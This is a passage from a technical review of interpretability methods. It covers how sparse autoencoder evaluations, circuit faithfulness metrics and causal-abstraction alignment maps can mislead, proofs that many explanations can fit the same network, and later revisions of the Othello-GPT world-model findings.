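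Spurious correlation removal, one of the tests, failed this check. It trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the SAE features most associated with gender. The oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 features instead of the usual 10, SAEs that better matched the true features tended to score lower. On a real language model, scores at that setting also fell as SAE training went on. Scores on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, fell in the same way, and at that test's usual setting they had no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true features.

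Concept detection tracked the truth much better, but it couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features per classifier, almost every trained SAE detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a version that used 113 datasets instead of five. Still, most scores could not distinguish SAEs that differed in one training setting, because random variation between runs was too large.

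An average that counts every feature equally can also hide problems in the features that matter most, because it gives those few features almost no weight. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs, each with thousands of features, and found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant.

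### Using SAEs without unique features

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that learned features scored higher on automated interpretability than both neurons and random directions. The results from random networks limit what researchers can infer from this about computation, but it does suggest that sparse autoencoders give them units they can describe.

Defenders also recommend SAEs for generating hypotheses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on this use, one of which advises using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. This use addresses the problem Olah described, that the right hypothesis about a neuron may never occur to anyone. If researchers then test each hypothesis on the original network, it matters less that an SAE trained with another seed would have produced different ones.

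For known concepts, other tools often work better than SAEs. Chanin cites research in which ordinary probes outperformed probes built on SAE features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) propose judging SAEs by comparing their features on a specific task with a dictionary built from known concepts relevant to that task.

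Newer designs reduce the variation between seeds. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* trains features in a fixed order, so that the first few must reconstruct the activation as well as they can before later ones add detail. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature, explained 90.2% of the variance, and 3.8% of its features were unstable. In a TopK SAE that explained as much variance, 11.8% were unstable, though it used slightly fewer features per input. They also built an SAE from the most stable features of many runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

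A stable design can still converge on the wrong features every time. JumpReLU recovered far fewer true features than TopK on the synthetic activations that Korznikov and colleagues generated. In GPT-2, the original design with a sparsity penalty was the most stable, with at most 0.6% of features unstable, but it explained less variance than TopK at similar sparsity.

A different response is to describe groups of directions instead of single features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE span nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80 features, but the directions they learned in the plane varied between runs, with a given direction reappearing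 in only about a quarter of them.

This suggests that some unstable features are different sets of axes for the same region, like the rotated descriptions of the residual stream. A researcher could then delete or swap the whole region without deciding which axes are correct. In GPT-2, though, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the entire stream's, which is too large for a single unit of explanation.

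## Testing whole circuits

A circuit is a claim about the way many parts of a network work together, so researchers usually test it by running it alone. They replace the output of each part outside the circuit, for example with that part's average output, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two names when only $C$ runs normally. They replaced every other head's output with its mean over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

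A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance on the task. For the IOI circuit, $F$ was the average logit difference. $F(M)$ was 3.56 and $F(C)$ was 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, as Wang and colleagues reported.

Faithfulness cannot detect missing duplicates. If a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and needs only one of them to answer correctly, $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

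$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If we propose $C_1$ as the circuit and delete all of it, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using $C_2$.

Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some subset $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the example, deleting one component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is working, but it breaks the circuit once $C_2$ is gone.

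Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's total. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model left small gaps between their logit differences. But a search that built subsets one head at a time to widen the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

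Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. But deleting random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how the test was run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

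- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output (a node) or only what it sends to one other component (an edge)
- what to insert as a replacement
- whether to do so at every token or only at some
- whether to remove the original signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

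Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it in terms of edges but tested it by replacing nodes. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, at the tokens the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They consider this version of the test the closest match to the original hypothesis. The score fell when they inserted activations from other prompts instead of mean activations, and also when they intervened at every token.

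A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives $2/2.5 = 80\%$. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even if the circuit behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

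Some of these choices change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge looks unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because the position information stays intact, but it looks essential when the replacement is zeros, which destroy that information. An earlier benchmark had defined the true circuit using zeros but tested discovery methods that used other inputs, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and researchers can compare two scores only if they come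 from the same test.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Automated discovery methods search for circuits with high faithfulness, so problems with the score affect which circuits researchers find. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. They considered a circuit better if its answers matched the model's more often on 100 other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the worse circuit has the higher faithfulness.

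The researchers began with known circuits and swapped some of their components for components from outside the circuit. This step uses no discovery method, so any misranking comes from the evaluation. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on four language-model tasks. Replacing activations with zeros often gave much worse results. On Greater-Than, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

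Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. The table shows results for the four language-model tasks when the replacements came from other prompts.

| Method | How it chooses edges | Misranked pairs | Average loss in matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Attribution patching applied to each edge | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
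| EAP-IG | The same, with gradients averaged between two inputs | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | Removes an edge if the output barely changes | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | Trains a mask that keeps or drops each edge | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence gave similar rates. However, the losses are only about one or two prompts in a hundred. Two nearly equal circuits can swap ranks because the two measurements use different prompts. The two measures also capture different things, since a tiny shift in probability can reverse a close decision. The large losses with zeros are harder to explain in these ways.

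Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacements. Components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and false signals may affect two circuits differently. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked by faithfulness on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

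The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and restoring most of the connections makes any circuit resemble the full model. The cases that needed few connections are therefore the most informative. Measuring how often the same search reverses rankings that were already correct would provide a useful comparison.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small sometimes chooses the wrong name, and a full explanation of its behaviour should account for those choices too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 IOI prompts, and the model got 884 of them wrong. They measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the model, separately for its right and wrong answers. Edge Pruning, shown in the table, is another method that trains a mask over edges.

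| Circuit | Size | Matches right answers, means inserted | Matches errors, means inserted | Matches errors, other prompts' activations inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The task has only two names to choose from, so when the circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right answer. The circuit from Wang and colleagues therefore performs the task better than the model it is meant to explain. Because the model's errors are so rare, the circuit would still agree with it almost 99% of the time.

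Errors tend to be close decisions, which any disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. The gap in agreement between right answers and errors remained for every IOI circuit but shrank in several tests on science questions. One Llama circuit agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers, 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of right answers that were close decisions, so it had trouble with close decisions in general.

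The rarity of errors in the data used for discovery explains only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI with half the total weight on errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A defender of the original circuit could reply that it was meant to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds at IOI, and that the errors come from unrelated influences. Zhang and colleagues looked for those influences by adding to the circuit heads at particular tokens. With 63 additions, the circuit matched 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind matched at most 41.3% of the errors. Simply shifting the output towards the repeated name matched 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on right answers.

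The added heads work partly through heads Wang and colleagues had already identified. One added head sends the S-inhibition heads information about the object being given, which changes how they steer the name movers. Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information in the added heads with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had newly reproduced the model's errors. The model's choice of recipient can therefore depend on what is given, which the explanation "output the name that occurs once" leaves out.

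### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should contain much the same parts on every example of that task, and different parts from the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both properties on five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used EAP-IG to select the highest-scoring 10% of parts. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples. If $C_i$ is the set selected for example $i$, then

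$$\text{reuse} = \text{average of } \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy after deleting its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task after deleting the other tasks' circuits. They did this twice, once with whole heads and MLP blocks as the circuits' parts and once with single MLP neurons.

| Parts | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
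| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When circuits were made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, deleting the circuit for one task harmed another task about as much as deleting that task's own circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These experiments replaced activations with zeros, which can do a lot of unrelated damage, but replacing them with their means led to the same conclusions. Most neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons in the one model tested.

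Low specificity is not necessarily an error. A model may use the same general operations for many tasks, and the paper suggests this reuse could help it generalise. The shared components would then be worth studying, but they would not explain what distinguishes addition from IOI.

Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The researchers also built circuits with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the network. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

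### Variation between examples, samples and analysts

Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from the measurements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of replacing each edge in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean, but with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. For an edge with an average effect of 2, the exact effects would typically range from about 1 to 3, while the estimates could easily fall below zero on some inputs.

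Discovery methods then average these scores and apply a cut-off, so small differences near the cut-off produce different circuits. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original and reran EAP-IG on each. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats some of the others. Over three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, so the circuits were more stable than the first figure suggests. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum average overlap of 0.8 in the resampling test for calling a circuit stable.

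Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, two versions of the method produced IOI circuits of only six and nine edges, which shared one edge, for an overlap of 0.07. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts. Because neither circuit reproduced the model's behavior, their low overlap is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

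More data or better estimates may reduce this instability but, as Méloux and colleagues point out, they cannot remove non-identifiability.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many settings together. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same system. Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and combined published options for seven choices, including the discovery objective, the replacement and the metric. This gave 15,840 ways to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

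A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described many components in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a few components in late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

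Much of this variation comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with one of 10,000. Between circuits of equal size, statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the original figure only to 59.4%. Mahale reports these qualifications alongside the main result. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, no better than guessing between two names, so an analyst could reasonably reject them before writing any statement.

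### Many circuits or one mechanism

Different circuits may also be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more words, then sees the first five again and must predict the target. The task is the same for rare and common words, so the researchers built one dataset for each of four word-frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times on each dataset for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

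The circuits looked specialised because, in every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The researchers then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found only for one band. The average gain in accuracy on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added edges came from. Random edges helped very little. This suggests that the added edges don't perform a step that only rare words need, since such edges should have helped mainly with rare words.

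Most of the band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three runs, so they were largely artifacts of the search. When a network has several routes for the same information, ACDC may keep any one of them, and a small change in the data can affect which one it keeps. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. These conclusions depended on keeping only the selected edges. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, as many studies do, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

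A control experiment showed that the method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected differences in both the function and the structure of their circuits.

Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but those in the GPT-2 study did not. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among large circuits that were right about 95% of the time, so the many poor circuits do not fully explain the low agreement.

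Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but do not correct for chance agreement. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with the same accuracy $p$ and independent errors would agree on $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of examples, which is 79% to 92% over that range. The reported agreement therefore does not show that the circuits fail on the same prompts. The transfer results are better evidence for a shared mechanism, but they measure average accuracy, which could be the same for two different mechanisms.

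Applying both sets of tests to the same circuits could settle the disagreement. The circuits should be accurate and equal in size but found with different methods and settings. If they are versions of one mechanism, they should work on each other's inputs and reproduce the same errors of the full model more often than expected by chance. Changing an intermediate step should also have the same effect in each circuit. In IOI, for example, reversing the signal about the repeated name's position makes the full model choose the wrong name, and it should do the same in every circuit. If two accurate circuits responded differently, at most one could be computing the answer as the model does.

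## Proofs that many explanations fit the same network

Some disagreement between circuits comes from noise or the analyst's settings, and better measurement can reduce it. But several explanations may pass the same test even with unlimited data. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence.

### Why more recordings do not help

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. No amount of looking at them or weighing them will tell them apart, but a magnet will. Hypotheses that no available test can separate form an equivalence class. Recording activations on ordinary inputs is like weighing the filings. More recordings make the measurement more precise, but they don't separate hypotheses that need a different kind of test.

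*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of the problem. One is underspecification, in which many models fit the same observations. Suppose a unit reads two binary signals, $a$ and $b$. It outputs 0 when both are 0, and 1 when only one of them is 1. Both "$a$ or $b$" and "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" fit these observations, because they differ only when both signals are 1. If no ordinary input produces that combination, recording more ordinary inputs will not show which explanation is right.

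In overdetermination, several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. A simple case is the two-node network described earlier, in which $A$ and $B$ both copy the input and either alone can set the output to 1. Recording the nodes doesn't help distinguish their roles because their values are always equal.

Behaviour alone is even weaker evidence of how a network works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track with 100% accuracy whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in over 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

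### Counting every explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines trained networks small enough for researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that were always correct. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR. To do this, they chose a cut-off above which a neuron's activation counts as 1, and checked that the gate matched the neuron's inputs and output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

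They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that hold its intermediate values. For two formulas, they found 159 minimal placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning every swap had the effect the formula predicts.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Some differ only in what a neuron would do if it received 0 from a NAND gate and 1 from a NOR gate. That never happens, because NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0. If we ignore such differences, six interpretations remain. They still conflict, because one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate with a cut-off of −0.003 but a NOR gate with a cut-off of 0.321.

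Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the full network has at least that many unless its earlier layers contain none.

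### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can search a language model for alternative circuits, though nobody can list them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero.

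Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backups, which respond to a deletion. Their own control complicates this conclusion, because accuracy fell to 46.2% when they removed only the first circuit, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search may have built a new way to do the task out of GPT-2's parts.

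Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested smaller groups of neurons on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone (which country the tower is in). This often changed the model's preferred answer from "Paris" to the intermediate answer, "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some of the questions where replacing the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

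Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. The experiment also identifies only neurons that can change an answer, which may not be the ones that normally produce it.

### Any algorithm fits, given a flexible enough map

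Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with an arbitrary reversible function $\phi$, which they call an alignment map. They prove that, for any network and any algorithm, some $\phi$ makes every swap of naturally occurring values match perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
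- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

An algorithm with one intermediate variable $v$ shows why many explanations can fit the same network. Let $\phi$ map the activation for input $x$ to the pair $(v(x), n(x))$, where $n(x)$ is a number that identifies the input. Suppose we replace $v(x)$ with $v(x')$ from another input. If the two values are equal, the pair is unchanged and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, the new pair belongs to no real input, so we can define $\phi^{-1}$ to send it to any unused activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network itself never needs to compute $v$, because $\phi$ computes it.

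To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. On this task, the most flexible map achieved an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights.

The IOI experiments used Pythia language models and a variable that records the order of the names. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size tested. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, since they don't solve the task.

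But a perfect map may exist without being learnable. For an algorithm whose variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. In the IOI task, the learned map failed when the test prompts used names absent from training, as we would expect if it had memorised the names.

### What justifies a limit on the map?

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot memorise an answer for every input. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached perfect alignment only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify concluding that the model's representations are linear. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

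*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that if we can match physical states to computational states however we like, claims that a system implements a computation become trivial. The paper accepts that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, but argues that few of these algorithms explain much, because a good explanation also predicts behaviour on new inputs.

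For example, a child may judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, then compare the results. If this method is general, the child should also succeed with arrows. An alignment map is more likely to support such predictions if it uses the network's own way of storing information. Linear maps are plausible candidates because later components can easily read information stored linearly. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

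Allowing only linear maps could still exclude real mechanisms. Some small recurrent networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position, and a linear map cannot separate the two. According to the paper, no causal variable is known to be stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. An alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping activations between "the man" and "the woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb's number. Makelov and colleagues' illusion worked similarly, but their second direction was normally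 dormant, whereas the model uses the singular-plural direction for ordinary grammar.

A suitable linear map provably exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

They also found a likely case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable was whether to carry a one. Rotations alone could not align it, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. Deleting those two dimensions left accuracy at 98.8%, so accuracy hardly depended on them, although later layers may have compensated and hidden some of the effect.

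### Interpretability as a formal task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes stating three choices explicitly. The queries are the questions an explanation must answer, such as what the network outputs if we force a node to 1, and a distribution $\mu$ gives each query a weight. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes. The error measure $D$ compares an explanation's answer $S_e(q)$ with the true answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$, where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

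$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, apart from differences we have agreed to ignore. IIA equals one minus the risk when the queries are swaps and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

In the two-node network, suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each circuit keeps the nodes it leaves out at 0, even when an intervention would change them. The table shows how often each circuit gives the wrong output. The last column is a weighted average, with half the weight on normal runs and a quarter on each intervention.

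| Circuit | Normal runs | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 | Risk with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | ½ | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| $A$ only | 0 | 0 | ½ | ⅛ |
| $B$ only | 0 | ½ | 0 | ⅛ |
| Both nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When normal runs are the only query, three circuits fit exactly. Adding the two interventions leaves one. Adding queries can never increase the number of exact fits, because an explanation that is correct on every query in the longer list is also correct on every query in the shorter one. The number stays the same if the new queries don't distinguish the remaining candidates. This guarantee applies only to exact fits. If every explanation makes some errors, new queries can change which one has the lowest risk.

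Enlarging $\mathcal{E}$ has the opposite effect, since existing fits remain and new ones may appear. Allowing arbitrary non-linear maps makes $\mathcal{E}$ vastly larger. The paper therefore recommends restricting $\mathcal{E}$ to counter underspecification and adding more discriminating interventions to counter overdetermination.

### One true explanation, the simplest, or several

Non-identifiability doesn't refute realism, the view that a network runs one particular algorithm whether or not researchers can find it. But a realist who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

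Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit, could not single out one explanation in the exhaustive search, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In the two-node network, simplicity is no help in choosing between $A$ and $B$, and choosing the simplest circuit would mean rejecting the only one that predicts both interventions correctly.

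On the pragmatic view, several explanations may be acceptable if they support the predictions and interventions people need. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found may be similar, since edges found for one word-frequency band also helped with the others. But Mahale found that alternative IOI circuits succeeded and failed on different examples, so a user would have to choose between them.

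Whether two explanations are equally good depends on what they are used for. Either $A$ alone or $B$ alone is enough to predict the two-node network's normal output. But if an engineer trusts the explanation "$A$ only" and deletes $A$ to disable the behaviour, the network will still give the same answers through $B$.

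## Published findings that were later revised

Later work can revise a published finding in three ways. A refutation shows that a claim is false. A narrowing shows that it holds for fewer models, inputs or purposes than the original paper suggested. A reinterpretation keeps the measurements but explains them differently. A paper often makes several claims, and later work may refute one while confirming another.

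### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

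To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got it down to 1.7%. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". They also altered the activations until the probe classified one square differently, and checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

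*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
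| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels can determine whether a probe needs a nonlinear step. Let $m$ be 1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if $m \cdot t = 1$ and white if $m \cdot t = -1$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. So the nonlinear step may have been in the probe rather than in the network's representation.

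The linear probe's 75% score also fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about $0.53 + 0.47/2 \approx 76\%$. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with what simple features of the input predict. By this standard, information about where players have placed discs accounts for the linear probe's black-and-white score, but not for the result for "mine" and "yours".

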